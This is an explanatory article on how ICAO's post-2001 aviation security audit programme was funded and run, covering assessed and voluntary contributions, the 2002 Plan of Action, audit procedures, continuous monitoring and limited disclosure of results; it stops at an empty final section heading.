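# How ICAO's aviation security audits were funded after the September 2001 attacks

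## ICAO, its budget and aviation security before September 2001

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency in Montreal that sets international standards for civil aviation. In November 2002, after the September 2001 attacks in the United States, ICAO began to audit how each of its member states protected airports and aircraft against attack. States had to accept these audits, but ICAO at first paid for them from voluntary contributions. It moved about half of the cost into its regular budget for 2008–2010 and all of it for 2011–2013. By 2025 ICAO was reporting that its audit programmes again depended more on voluntary money and on experts lent by states. The episode also interests people outside aviation because some proposals for an international agency on artificial intelligence use ICAO as a model.

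### Who decides what

ICAO's founding treaty is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually called the Chicago Convention. Governments signed it in December 1944, and it came into force in April 1947. Its first article gives every state complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so ICAO has no airspace, airports or airlines of its own and works through what its members agree to do.

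All member states sit in the Assembly, which normally meets once every three years, approves the budget and gives ICAO its broad mandates by resolution. Between sessions, the Council is in charge. It had 33 member states in 2001, elected by the Assembly, and it sits permanently in Montreal, where it adopts standards and drafts the budget. The Secretariat, made up of paid staff under a Secretary General, carries out the programmes, including audits.

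Lozinskiy (2019), in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that the Council at times acted as an executive rather than a governing body, and that it was not always clear where governing ended and management began. In the budget round described in ICAO's *Report of the Administrative Commission* (2010), the Secretariat wrote a business plan of 52 programmes, scaled them down and presented them to the Council, which chose among them. When the draft budget reached the Assembly's Administrative Commission, which handles money matters, delegates from 51 states attended one or both of its two meetings and agreed unanimously to do without a budget working group. Whether a programme gets regular funding therefore depends largely on what the Council has already put in the draft.

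### How a security standard binds a state

ICAO sets out its technical rules in annexes to the Convention. *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) covers security. The first edition dates from 1975, and the annex is now in its twelfth. It deals with "acts of unlawful interference", ICAO's term for hijacking, sabotage and attacks on airports. States have a duty to follow the annex's standards but need only try to follow its recommended practices.

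A new standard takes effect some months after the Council adopts it. For instance, the Council adopted Amendment 10 to Annex 17 on 7 December 2001, and it became effective on 15 April 2002 and applicable on 1 July. The interval gives states time to object, and a majority of them can reject the standard. That had never happened by 1998, according to Assad Kotaite, then President of the Council, in an interview with *Flight International*.

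An individual state can also depart from a standard. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds it impracticable to comply, or thinks it necessary to do something different, must notify ICAO immediately. People in aviation call this filing a difference. The state needs nobody's approval and faces no deadline for bringing its practice into line.

The problem is that each state reports on itself. A government may have copied the screening rules into national law without knowing, or wanting to know, that guards at a provincial airport ignore them. It then files nothing and looks compliant. For flight safety, the Convention has a partial remedy. Article 33 requires states to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, and a state that doubts this has grounds to refuse. Nobody issues an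 equivalent certificate for a baggage check or an airport fence. A government worried about security at a foreign airport could still restrict flights from it, since Article 6 requires scheduled services to have that government's permission, but it would first have to find out for itself what was wrong there.

### Assessed and voluntary contributions

ICAO's main source of money is its regular budget. Under Article 61 of the Convention, the Council submits estimates for each year and the Assembly approves them for three years at a time, a period ICAO calls a triennium. Most of the income comes from assessed contributions, the shares that member states are legally bound to pay. According to ICAO's accounts for 2003, the Assembly had voted $57.6 million for that year, of which $50.3 million, or 87 per cent, was to come from assessments. In the budget for 2011–2013 the proportion was 93 per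 cent, with most of the rest coming from the surplus on ICAO's commercial activities.

ICAO calculates each state's percentage mainly from its national income and partly from the size of its air transport. A state assessed at 1 per cent would have owed about $503,000 for 2003. The full payment is due on the first day of the year.

Article 62 of the Convention allows the Assembly to suspend the voting rights of a member that fails to meet its financial obligations "within a reasonable period". The resolution that went before the 2010 Assembly set the threshold at arrears equal to three years of assessments. A state that far behind could keep or recover its vote by agreeing to pay its current dues in full and its old debt in instalments over up to ten years, or twenty for the poorest countries. From 2011, the resolution also barred suspended states from hosting meetings funded by the regular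 budget, and their nationals from standing for elected office in ICAO.

These sanctions are slow, and ICAO does not always get its money on time. According to the 2010 resolution, arrears had grown considerably in recent years and were causing serious cash-flow difficulties. Even so, an unpaid assessed contribution stays on ICAO's books as a debt. ICAO sends reminders at least three times a year, and a state that still does not pay eventually risks the sanctions.

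A state may make a voluntary contribution one year and stop the next, and ICAO can neither claim the money nor penalize the state. The donor may also earmark the contribution, that is, restrict it to a stated use. Spending financed by voluntary contributions is extra-budgetary, meaning that it falls outside the budget the Assembly approves. ICAO may still ask each state for a particular sum. For the security audits, it asked for "suggested contributions" calculated with the same percentages as assessments, but Article 62 did not apply to these contributions.

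States can also contribute staff through secondment, in which a government lends ICAO an expert and keeps paying all or part of the salary. Secondments can be very useful to an audit programme, which consists mostly of specialists' time and travel, but much of their cost appears in the lending government's accounts rather than ICAO's.

### Evaluations on request: the AVSEC Mechanism

Pan Am Flight 103 blew up over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270 people. The bomb was inside a radio cassette player, according to the ICAO Journal's tenth-anniversary issue. The Scottish court that tried the case found in 2001 that the suitcase containing the bomb had started in Malta and was transferred to another plane at Frankfurt. An airline's passengers therefore depend on security at airports other than the ones they use.

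ICAO responded in February 1989 with the AVSEC (aviation security) Mechanism, an assistance scheme. A state that wanted help could invite experts to carry out a technical evaluation of its security, and ICAO might later send a follow-up mission. ICAO also offered courses and crisis exercises, and had a network of ten training centres from Quito to Penang. Donor governments paid for the Mechanism through trust funds and attached conditions to the money. ICAO therefore could not send teams wherever security looked worst, because the state had to ask for help and the work had to fit what a donor was prepared to finance.

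In *The ICAO Aviation Security Programme*, a presentation from about 2004, Biernacki, an ICAO security officer, counted 140 states that had requested assistance, 120 technical evaluations and 35 follow-up missions. ICAO had 188 members by then, so 48 had not requested any assistance in roughly fifteen years. With fewer than one follow-up mission for every three evaluations, ICAO had little first-hand knowledge of whether its advice had changed anything.

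According to Biernacki, the evaluations showed that many states were not implementing ICAO's security standards, and she listed this among the reasons for the compulsory audits that followed. The extent of the problem across all member states is harder to judge because states volunteered for evaluation. Governments that knew their airports were weak and wanted help had a reason to volunteer, which would make overall compliance look worse than it was. Governments with something to hide could decline, which would make it look better. Biernacki gave no compliance rates that would help to estimate the size of either bias.

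### The precedent: compulsory safety audits

Flight safety checks had gone from voluntary to compulsory a few years earlier. Concern arose at the 1992 Assembly that some states seemed unable to supervise their own airlines, pilots and aircraft, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* (2024), an article in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety. ICAO at first assessed states on request. By October 1998, Warwick reported, 85 of the 185 member states had requested an assessment, and ICAO had completed 70 assessments and 30 follow-ups.

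On 2 October 1998 the Assembly approved the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), to start on 1 January 1999. Its resolution, adopted by consensus, called for "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits of every member state. At first the programme covered three annexes, on the licensing of personnel, the operation of aircraft and airworthiness. The auditors examined each government's system of supervision and did not certify individual airlines.

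ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004) attributed the willingness of states that guard their sovereignty to accept this to mutual exposure. Pilots trained and licensed in one country fly all over the world, and aircraft maintained in one country cross the airspace of many others, so each state has an interest in how well the others supervise aviation. The Malta suitcase suggests that much the same holds for security. Members also agreed, as FlightGlobal reported at the time, that states should use the audits only for safety purposes and not for commercial gain. ICAO, however, gained the right to publish results after six months, which Warwick described as its first "enforcement" power.

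Flight International later reported that member states had occasionally refused, on grounds of sovereignty, to recognise ICAO's mandate to audit them. ICAO hoped to win them over by having an outside body certify the quality of its procedures, which suggests that it had few other means of persuasion.

Kotaite gave the first estimate of the three-year programme's cost, only $5 million, and told Warwick that nobody had questioned the budget. That comes to about $27,000 per state. Spread over three years, it is about 3 per cent of an annual regular budget the size of the one voted for 2003.

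The 1998 resolution did not settle how the safety audits would be funded in the long run and asked the Council for proposals. By 2001 the audit programme, USOAP, had its own appropriation in the regular budget, and an ICAO finance paper records that the Council carried $280,000 of it over into 2002. But in autumn 2001 the Assembly still asked the Council to phase "all of its activities" into the regular budget "in due course", which implies that the regular budget was not yet paying for everything. The regular budget most likely funded the core of USOAP from an early stage, with other resources covering the rest, though neither document gives the proportions.

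Staff lent by states were one of those other resources. ICAO said in its 2004 paper that it could not afford to employ all the auditors it needed and had to borrow experts for short and long periods. In its plan for 2005–2007, it assumed that it would have auditors on long-term loan for the whole three years. On that assumption, and with visits to an average of 32 states a year, it estimated that a much broader programme would cost $8.6 million, of which $7.4 million would be new money from the regular budget.

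ICAO said that $8.6 million was almost the same as it had needed to audit the three original annexes. That is well above Kotaite's early estimate of $5 million, but the difference may not be an overrun, because ICAO continued follow-up missions until 2004 and the estimate may have left them out. The gap suggests that the cost of a first round of visits is a poor guide to the cost of an audit programme that includes follow-up.

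### The position in September 2001

There was no such programme for security. Between 1963 and 1991 states had concluded five international agreements on hijacking, sabotage, violence at airports and the marking of plastic explosives, and Annex 17 had existed for a quarter of a century. But the annex had gaps, which the Council sought to fill with Amendment 10 three months after the attacks. The amendment extended the annex to domestic operations (all four aircraft hijacked on 11 September were on domestic flights) and required each state to run a national quality control programme to check its own security measures.

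Outside checks on states' aviation security were patchy. ICAO's evaluators visited only states that invited them, and USOAP did not cover Annex 17. The European Civil Aviation Conference, a regional body, developed a security audit programme, and ICAO later drew on its experience, but most ICAO members were outside the conference's area. Learmount reported that ICAO officials in 1998 named environmental oversight, rather than security, as the likely next subject for compulsory auditing after safety. They thought consensus even on this would take at least five years and possibly ten.

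The budget calendar made it harder to start audits quickly. The Assembly settled the regular budget for 2002–2004 at a session that ended on 5 October 2001, less than four weeks after the attacks, using a draft the Council had prepared before the attacks. The next regular budget would not begin until 2005. The Council could move money between programmes in the meantime, but the amounts were small. In 2001 it moved $77,000 out of administrative support, with $25,000 going to air transport and the rest to legal affairs. If security audits of 187 countries were to start before 2005, most of the money would have to come from outside the regular budget.

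## The decision to audit every state, October 2001 to June 2002

ICAO's Assembly met in Montreal from 25 September to 5 October 2001, with a record 1,130 participants from 169 states, according to TravelDailyNews' *Safety and security at the heart of key ICAO achievements for 2001*. On the first day Jane Garvey, head of the US Federal Aviation Administration, asked the other governments to help catch those responsible for the attacks, meet at a high level and draw up a detailed action plan. Her speech appears in full in International Information Programs' *U.S. Aviation Chief Urges Action to Address Air Travel Crisis* (2001), a US State Department page. She did not mention audits or who would pay for the plan.

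### From considering audits to ordering them

The Assembly responded with Resolution A33-1. According to ICAO, the delegates directed the Council and the Secretary General to "consider" an audit programme covering airport security and national security programmes, and told the Council to call a ministerial conference. FlightGlobal also reported in October 2001 that the delegates had voted only to consider an audit programme. But the US Transportation Secretary later told a summit in Washington that the Assembly had recommended creating a universal one (Mineta, 2002, *Remarks for the Honorable Norman Y. Mineta, Secretary of Transportation*).

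In the same resolution, the Assembly urged all states to contribute funds or staff to the AVSEC Mechanism and directed the Council to work towards "more stable funding" for ICAO's security work. ICAO's *Financial Statements for the Financial Period Ending 31 December 2002* show that it set up a trust fund for these voluntary contributions before the end of 2001. At that point, ICAO had not yet decided to audit any states.

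ICAO's Aviation Security Panel, which works on amendments to Annex 17, met on 5–9 November to prepare for the conference. In February, the week of the conference, Learmount reported that Europe and the United States, the likely donors, were in full agreement, and that ministers' attendance mattered because a major aim was to raise $15 million.

The conference took place on 19–20 February 2002. UN News' *UN civil aviation organization to develop new global airport security regime* reported 714 participants from 154 states, as well as observers from 24 international organizations. The Secretariat attached the conference's conclusions to ICAO's *AVSEC and future outlook* (2002), a paper for South American aviation authorities. The ministers found an "urgent need" for security audits and wanted them to be regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized, the same terms the Assembly had used for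 the safety audits in 1998. Auditors would check national authorities and a sample of airports, starting in 2003.

The ministers asked the Council to adopt a plan by 14 June 2002, the closing date of its 166th session, and it did so. The Aviation Security Plan of Action had 13 projects, of which the audits were Project 3. The ministers had also asked for work on new threats, stronger standards (especially for cockpit doors), coordination with regional audit schemes, and help for states in correcting deficiencies. But Kotaite called the audits the centrepiece in *Safety and Security in the War on Terrorism*. ICAO carried out the first audit in November 2002, slightly ahead of the ministers' timetable.

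Security audits became compulsory by a different route from safety audits. The Assembly had approved the safety programme in 1998, but the Council adopted the security programme in 2002 on the recommendation of a conference, more than two years before the next Assembly. Dobie reported in the security trade press that all 187 member states had endorsed the audits at the conference, but 33 of them did not attend.

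### What the ministers agreed about money

The conference dealt with funding under two agenda items, and the results do not quite match.

Under the item on audits, the ministers recommended larger voluntary contributions to the AVSEC Mechanism until ICAO could seek an allocation in the regular budget, which it should do "as soon as possible". In practice that meant 2005 at the earliest. The ministers asked ICAO to seek an allocation but did not commit anyone to granting one.

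Under the item on resources, the ministers put the additional cost of the Plan of Action at a minimum of $15.4 million for 2002–2004, all of it to come from voluntary contributions. They called the figure indicative and left the Council to study it further. For the years after 2004 they named two ways of making the funding more stable:

- ICAO could raise the assessed contributions that finance its regular budget.
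- All states could make a long-term commitment to regular voluntary contributions, at a suggested level that the Council would set.

The second option looks much like an assessment, since every state would know its share, but states would not have to pay it. A government at Montreal could therefore endorse both a move to regular funding as soon as possible and a voluntary scheme with no end date.

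A government that preferred the first option, regular funding, could expect a larger bill because the ministers wrote specifically of an increase in assessments. An allocation in the regular budget does not have to raise assessments, because the Assembly can cut something else instead.

The ministers also recommended that states lift their individual restrictions on contributions to the AVSEC Mechanism, so that ICAO could use all the money in its trust funds immediately. Unrestricted money mattered more for compulsory audits than it had for evaluations on request, because auditors who must visit every state cannot limit themselves to the places and purposes that donors prefer. The request succeeded only in part, since ICAO paid for the plan's projects from both general and earmarked funds, according to its accounts for 2002.

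The ministers asked for "financial, human and/or otherwise in kind" resources, so governments that had trained inspectors but no budget line for a new contribution to ICAO could provide staff instead of money.

### What the $15.4 million covered

Press reports gave several other figures. UN News put the plan's cost at about $17 million over its first two years, including more than $15 million in new contributions. Agence Europe (2002) also gave $17 million, but for the three years 2002–2004. Dobie gave a minimum cost of $17.1 million, with about $15.7 million to come from voluntary pledges.

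Most of these figures are consistent if the total cost was about $17 million and ICAO had to raise $15.4 million of it as new money. The remaining $1.7 million or so would have come from resources ICAO already had. None of the reports identifies those resources, but the AVSEC Mechanism's trust funds held some money, and Biernacki later reported that the regular budget for 2002–2004 also paid for part of ICAO's security work. The "two years" may loosely describe the period from the plan's adoption in mid-2002 to the end of 2004. The $300,000 difference between Dobie's $15.7 million and the conference's $15.4 million remains unexplained. The conference's figure is better to use because the ministers approved it.

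The reports also differ on what the money was for. Dobie, Agence Europe and FreightWaves' *ICAO Approves Worldwide Mandatory Aviation Security Audit Program* described $17 million as the cost of the audits. In the conference's text, the $15.4 million was for the whole Plan of Action. The audits alone must have cost less, but the ministers did not say how much.

The $15.4 million came to about $5.1 million a year over three years, or 9 per cent of the regular budget the Assembly had voted for 2002. It was also about $82,000 per member state, three times what Kotaite had first estimated for the safety audits, although the $15.4 million also had to cover a dozen other projects. The sum was tiny compared with what governments were spending at home. Canada's December 2001 budget alone committed $2.2 billion to aviation security, according to Transport Canada (2002). ICAO's request to all its members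 together was about 1 per cent of that at the exchange rate it was using.

### Why the money was voluntary

The ministers' conclusions do not explain why they relied on voluntary contributions. The most obvious reason is the timing of the budget, since the draft budget for 2002–2004 dated from July 2001. ICAO's list of Assembly papers includes an addendum and a correction to that draft from 21 September, ten days after the attacks, but these could hardly have included a costed audit programme because the Assembly had not yet asked anyone to consider one.

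The Council could still approve supplementary spending between Assemblies, and according to ICAO's accounts it added $1.2 million to the regular budget in 2002. That year ICAO also charged $250,000 to the regular budget for the new AVSEC trust fund, although the Assembly had appropriated nothing for it.

ICAO also had an account for old debts paid off by states that had been three or more years in arrears. The 2001 Assembly had agreed that ICAO could spend this money on aviation security, among other things. The account held $3.1 million at the end of 2001, about 60 per cent of what the plan needed in an average year. By the end of 2002 ICAO had spent only $125,000 from it, all on follow-up to safety audits. So ICAO could probably have started the security audits with its own money, but it could not have financed the whole plan to the end of 2004.

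Speed was probably another reason to rely on voluntary contributions. Garvey had told the Assembly that governments must move swiftly, and the ministers wanted work to begin as soon as the Council had adopted the plan. ICAO could spend a voluntary contribution when it arrived, without waiting for an Assembly, and it already had trust funds to receive the money. But it had to persuade governments one by one, and in August 2003, according to Biernacki, it still had not secured funding for the full first round of audits.

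A third possible reason is that governments did not want ICAO's budget to grow, though the evidence for this is indirect. The 2001 Assembly set aside $11.7 million of ICAO's cash surplus for use in 2002–2004, including $6.8 million to keep assessments down and $3.9 million to continue and expand the safety audits. Even a popular audit programme was therefore growing on surplus money rather than higher assessments. The $6.8 million would have covered 44 per cent of the security plan's additional cost. But the Assembly may well have kept these allocations from the July draft, in which case they show a general preference for low assessments rather than a refusal to pay for security. Neither the conference's conclusions nor the press reports mention any government objecting to regular funding for the audits.

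But the Assembly's calendar explains the voluntary funding only up to 2004. The ministers kept a voluntary scheme open after that, when the Assembly could vote regular funding. The most likely explanation is that some governments were unwilling to commit in advance to higher assessments.

### The first pledges and the first doubts

Canada announced a contribution of $350,000 on the opening day of the conference. Transport Canada's press release was domestic, so it probably meant Canadian dollars, which would be about US$225,000. The money was reserved for the audit programme, although the conference went on to ask donors to lift their restrictions. The United States had set aside $1.5 million for the first year, according to Dobie. Together the two pledges covered about 11 per cent of the $15.4 million.

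The following week, FlightGlobal noted that nobody else had yet pledged anything. It called the fundraising "a good first test" of whether the world would back its words with money. A week gave governments little time to find money outside their budgets, so the small number of early donors is weak evidence of how many would eventually pay.

FlightGlobal argued that the United States needed no persuading to pay, because its airlines were more likely targets than almost any others. Poor countries' airlines faced much less risk, it said, and their governments had more urgent things to spend money on. On this reasoning, ICAO could expect money mainly from a few rich and threatened states, while much of the work would be in countries with little reason to pay for it. FlightGlobal also said that airlines should not expect governments to find the whole sum, and the ministers had appealed to the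 industry as well as to states.

Swissinfo's *Aviation ministers take steps to improve airline security* reported that a number of states were also reluctant to open their security systems to outside review, even though they had agreed to it. Urs Haldimann of the Swiss Federal Aviation Office, who chaired a later meeting in Montreal, said that in principle they could no longer withdraw, but he had earlier said that ICAO would need both carrot and stick for states that refused. Although the audits were called "mandatory", Dobie reported that ICAO's experts would need each state's permission before starting.

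Haldimann said the reluctance came particularly from states that now faced "huge investments". South American delegates had argued at the February conference that not all states faced the same threat and that security measures should reflect this. They also argued that they should seek compensation for the expense if a state outside the region imposed its own requirements on them.

The Plan of Action offered little help with such costs. According to FlightGlobal, ICAO insisted that it would provide training, not money. FlightGlobal thought the poorest countries would also need equipment. The ministers referred states with deficiencies to ICAO's technical cooperation programme and to other funds that also depended on donors. One of these, the International Financial Facility for Aviation Safety, did not exist until the Council established it in December 2002. At the end of that month, its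 account held $226,144.

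## How a security audit is carried out

In July 2002, a month after the Council adopted the Plan of Action, ICAO set up a unit to run the Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP). The unit was part of the Secretariat's Air Transport Bureau and reported directly to the bureau's director. According to Biernacki, its staff included managers and administrators, as well as team leaders and auditors on loan from states.

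### One audit from start to finish

ICAO audited Jamaica in September 2003, during the programme's first year. A progress report to the Assembly (ICAO, 2004) listed Norman Manley airport in Kingston as the only airport the auditors examined there, and set out the timetable for audits in general.

On that timetable, Jamaica would have received a memorandum of understanding between March and May 2003, four to six months before the audit. This is an agreement between ICAO and the state on the terms of the audit, including the deadlines that follow it. ICAO adapted it for each state from a model that the Council had endorsed. The state's signature is presumably the permission that Dobie mentioned.

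ICAO also sent the state a questionnaire about its security laws, policies and procedures, and used the answers to plan the visit. The questions covered differences from ICAO's standards, so a government that had never filed a difference had to consider whether it should.

A typical team had four auditors and stayed eight days, though ICAO adjusted both numbers for larger or more complicated states. At the national authority, the auditors examined how the state supervised aviation security, and at the airport they examined the measures actually in place. They judged both against the standards in Annex 17, but not its recommended practices.

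At the airport, ICAO's auditors could compare the written rules with what guards and screeners did. But the state knew the audit dates months ahead and could prepare, so the auditors probably saw better security than usual.

The team briefed the state before leaving. ICAO then had 60 calendar days to send its report, and the state had another 60 to submit a corrective action plan. Both periods could be longer if the report needed translating. Jamaica's report was due in late November 2003, and ICAO had the country's plan by the end of July 2004. ICAO normally made a follow-up visit in the second year after an audit to see the results for itself.

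The notice period and the two 60-day limits have not changed since, according to ICAO's *The Audit Process*, which describes current audits. States now also agree to return the questionnaire at least 60 days before the audit. However, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Security Audit Programme* (2020), the paperwork often arrives only days before the audit, which adds to the auditors' work.

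ICAO has become stricter about the plans. It asks states for detailed actions on every recommendation, with realistic dates and a named office responsible for each, according to its *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Report* (2026), a set of slides from a seminar in Nairobi. (CMA stands for the continuous monitoring approach, the current audit method.) ICAO takes about 60 days to review a plan and sends it back if the proposed actions fall short. States get ICAO's opinion of the plan roughly six months after the audit ends, but they receive draft findings on the last day of the audit, and ICAO encourages them to start work immediately.

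### Choosing the states and airports

ICAO intended to audit every member, so its selection criteria determined when each state was audited. Biernacki listed several that concerned security or fairness: a Council request for an urgent audit after an incident, a problem known to other parts of ICAO, a state volunteering, and balance between regions.

When scheduling audits, ICAO also had to consider travel connections, United Nations reports on local security, the availability of certified team leaders, national and religious holidays, and the dates of its own safety audits and of European security audits. It still tries to pair neighbouring states to save time and money. An early audit therefore did not indicate that ICAO considered a state's security especially weak.

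According to Biernacki, ICAO audited 2 per cent of a state's airports, with a minimum of one and a maximum of three. A state with 50 airports or fewer had one audited, a state with 51 to 100 had two, and the largest had three. According to ICAO's progress report, however, three airports were audited only in the states with the most scheduled departures. In China, for example, auditors visited Beijing, Xi'an and Kunming in May 2004. More than 90 per cent of states were to have only one airport audited in the first round.

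ICAO chose the airport based on passenger numbers, flights, the type of operations and any known concerns. It was usually the country's main international airport. That choice makes sense if the aim is to cover as many international passengers as possible, but the main airport is also likely to have the best equipment and the most government attention. The audit provides little direct evidence about provincial airports. The auditors' findings at the national authority are more useful for judging those, since a government that does not inspect its largest airport is unlikely to inspect the small ones.

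### Training and certifying the auditors

Candidates had to take a training course and then pass a written and an oral examination before ICAO put them on its roster of certified auditors. The examinations tested their skills and their knowledge of the audit method. By 31 July 2004 ICAO had held 13 courses, and the roster had 128 experts from 63 states.

ICAO planned 40 audits a year from 2005, each with four auditors. Filling those 160 places from a roster of 128 experts would average 1.25 audits per expert per year, a light load provided that their employers released them. Using lent auditors saved money, and ICAO also valued a broad roster because it involved more states in running the programme and because the experts took what they had learned back to their own countries.

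The audits reduced confidentiality because auditors from several countries saw another country's security weaknesses. ICAO wrote security instructions for handling audit information and put reports and working papers under physical controls.

Candidate auditors now take a course and then complete on-the-job training before ICAO certifies them. In a report to the Assembly on its audit programmes, ICAO (2025) reported one course a year from 2022 to 2024, in Abu Dhabi, Kenya and Fiji, with 33 successful candidates in all. The roster then had 143 auditors, compared with 145 at the end of 2015 (ICAO, *Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP)*), so new auditors have roughly replaced those who left.

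### From compliance to oversight

In the first cycle of audits, from 2002 to 2007, ICAO measured compliance with Annex 17. Such an audit can establish that screening at one airport met the standard in a given week. It is weaker evidence that screening will meet the standard the following year, because that depends on whether the state checks its own airports and can make them correct any faults.

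ICAO's auditors repeatedly found that many states did not supervise security at their airports effectively, as ICAO wrote in *A roadmap to better security* (International Airport Review, 2005). The authority responsible sometimes lacked the legal power to act on what it found. ICAO argued that the authority must be able to compel corrections through sanctions or operating restrictions, and that inspectors should not be involved in the measures they inspect.

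In the second cycle, from January 2008 to June 2013, the auditors therefore concentrated on each state's capacity for oversight. They still measured compliance with Annex 17, and added the security provisions of Annex 9, which covers border formalities and travel documents. To assess oversight they used eight "critical elements", which ICAO's *The Critical Elements* defines in detail. In brief, a state needs:

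1. Legislation that gives effect to ICAO's security standards and suits the size and complexity of its aviation.
2. National programmes and regulations that turn the legislation into standard procedures, equipment and infrastructure.
3. A designated authority for aviation security, with enough staff and money, that coordinates the other government agencies involved.
4. Minimum qualifications and regular training for the authority's technical staff, and training for the industry.
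5. Technical guidance, tools and security-critical information for the people who carry out oversight.
6. Certification and approval of people and organizations before they start security work, such as the certification of screeners.
7. Quality control, meaning the state's own audits, inspections and tests of whether they still meet the requirements.
8. Procedures for resolving security concerns, including analysis of deficiencies, tracking of repairs and enforcement.

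A government can pass a law and leave it unchanged for some years, but it needs permanent staff to keep certifying, inspecting and enforcing. With the change of method, ICAO therefore shifted its attention from security measures at airports to the budget and powers of the office responsible for finding faults in them.

Auditors turn these concepts into scores with a list of "protocol questions". In 2020 the list had 475 questions on Annex 17, each linked to one standard and one critical element. An auditor marks each question satisfactory, not satisfactory, not applicable or undetermined, with no half marks. ICAO calculates two figures from the answers:

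- The sustainability indicator is the average score across the eight critical elements.
- The compliance indicator is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of applicable questions. Since late 2019 ICAO has used only 230 questions for this, because the others tested oversight rather than compliance.

The sustainability and compliance indicators can both mislead. The sustainability indicator can hide a weak area: in a sample report in the Nairobi slides, it is 77.8 per cent for a state that scores 100 per cent for legislation but only 58 per cent for quality control. The compliance indicator gives every question the same weight, so a gap in a written programme can lower a state's score as much as a failure in baggage screening.

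A topic's score may depend on very few questions. The sample state scores zero on applying security measures to domestic flights, a topic with only two compliance questions. ICAO explained to states that domestic flights can have security even when this score is zero. The zero means that the state did not use a suitable risk assessment to choose its measures and that the auditors found at least one measure unsatisfactory at an airport they visited.

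### Continuous monitoring since 2015

The 2010 Assembly asked the Council to study whether the security programme could adopt the continuous monitoring that ICAO was introducing for safety audits. The Council approved a security version in October 2012, according to Uniting Aviation's *A new direction*. ICAO tested it in 2014 and, according to ICAO's *The Future of the Programme*, put it fully into effect on 1 January 2015.

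Under this approach ICAO no longer gives every state the same audit in a fixed cycle. It schedules audits according to risk and, as ICAO's *USAP CMA Activities* explains, chooses between three main types:

- Documentation-based audits are for states with the most developed security and oversight. ICAO still visits these states from time to time.
- Oversight-focused audits are for states whose oversight and quality control exist but are not yet good enough. Auditors visit and may cover all subjects or only some.
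- Compliance-focused audits are for states with little or no quality control of their own. Auditors visit and spend more time watching security measures in operation.

ICAO relies on a state's own inspectors where it trusts them and sends its auditors to inspect in their place where it does not. Relying on the state's inspectors saves travel and expert time, but an audit based on documents has some of the weakness of self-reporting, because nobody from ICAO checks whether the paperwork matches what happens at the airport.

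A state can also request an extra audit if it covers ICAO's costs. It then has a say in the type, scope and date, which ICAO otherwise decides, but ICAO treats the results in the same way. Some states get help before an audit. ICAO already did this in the second cycle, when earlier results or questionnaires suggested that a state would benefit more from assistance than from an audit. It now identifies such states on a secure website open to other members. ICAO can also skip countries that are too dangerous to visit, so its "universal" audits have never covered every state.

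The memorandum of understanding is another limit. By 31 January 2020, five years after continuous monitoring began, 171 of ICAO's 193 member states had signed the version that covers it.

Recent visits have been longer than the eight days of 2003. BusinessDay (2024) reported that four auditors would spend two weeks in Nigeria and cover the airports at Lagos and Abuja. ICAO's audit of Thailand in November 2025 also lasted two weeks. It covered the aviation authority, two airports, and the immigration, customs and consular services, according to The Nation's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025). The wider scope probably explains some of the extra time.

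### What other states may know

At first ICAO gave each audit report only to the state it had audited. A list of an airport's weaknesses would be useful to an attacker, and governments might have refused to cooperate if they had expected ICAO to publish the reports. ICAO had more freedom to publish the results of its safety audits.

ICAO told all members which states and airports it had audited. A government with concerns could then ask another state for its report, which that state could share or withhold. This arrangement was best suited to governments that already trusted each other. A state that had a bad report and did not intend to act on it had a strong reason to refuse.

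The Council made a first exception for late corrective action plans, instructing ICAO to tell all members which states were more than 60 days overdue. According to ICAO, seven states were that late on 31 July 2007. A state could stay off this list by submitting a plan, whether or not it carried the plan out.

In *The Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP)*, a paper for the 2007 Assembly, the United States said that a small number of states had made little or no progress on ICAO's recommendations, and called for more transparency through notices to other states. The Assembly directed the Council to consider limited disclosure, so that states would know about unresolved concerns without sensitive information becoming public.

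Members can now see two charts for each state audited under continuous monitoring, one for the critical elements and one for compliance with Annex 17. ICAO posts the charts on the secure website, along with some information from the second cycle. The reports remain confidential.

The charts and the procedure that allows four months for a plan do not help in an emergency, so in February 2010 the Council approved a faster procedure for "significant security concerns". ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* defines such a concern as a case in which a state's authority allows aviation to continue although critical controls do not meet minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. The controls include passenger and baggage screening, cargo security and access to restricted areas.

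The team leader tells the state about a preliminary concern during the audit. An ICAO committee then decides whether to confirm it. If it does, the state receives written notice within 15 days of the final briefing and has at most another 15 days to act. If the state misses that deadline, ICAO tells all other members that an unresolved concern exists, without giving details. After three months it also discloses the subject area. ICAO removes the notice only after sending a mission to check the correction and submitting the results to the committee.

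### What happens to a state that fails

ICAO cannot fine a state, close an airport or ground an airline because of an audit result. Its *USAP Principles* puts sovereignty first among the programme's nine principles and leaves decisions about corrective action to the state. An audit report therefore contains recommendations, even where the underlying standard is binding.

ICAO can keep up the pressure. It sends reminders for late plans, and its regional offices follow the progress of the others. It can refer a state to its Monitoring and Assistance Review Board, a group of senior officials under the Secretary General, on any of several grounds:

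- a confirmed significant security concern
- rejecting audits or repeatedly postponing them
- submitting no corrective action plan
- failing to carry out a plan

The board proposes a course of action for the state, which may include assistance. If that does not work, the board can refer the state to the Council for "special consideration and possible further action". The slides do not specify what that further action might be.

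Only other governments can impose heavier consequences. A government that learns of an unresolved concern in another state can ask to see the audit report, require extra screening for flights from that state, or refuse permission for scheduled services. For a state that depends on tourism or air freight, losing flights could cost far more than fixing the deficiency.

The strength of this threat depends on the state at the other end of the route. A government with many incoming flights and its own security experts can make serious demands, while a small state that relies on one foreign airline may have little choice but to keep accepting its flights. The notice also leaves out the airport's name and the exact problem, so a government needs the cooperation of the state concerned to respond with anything narrower than general restrictions.

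## The voluntary fund: what was asked, received and spent, 2002–2007

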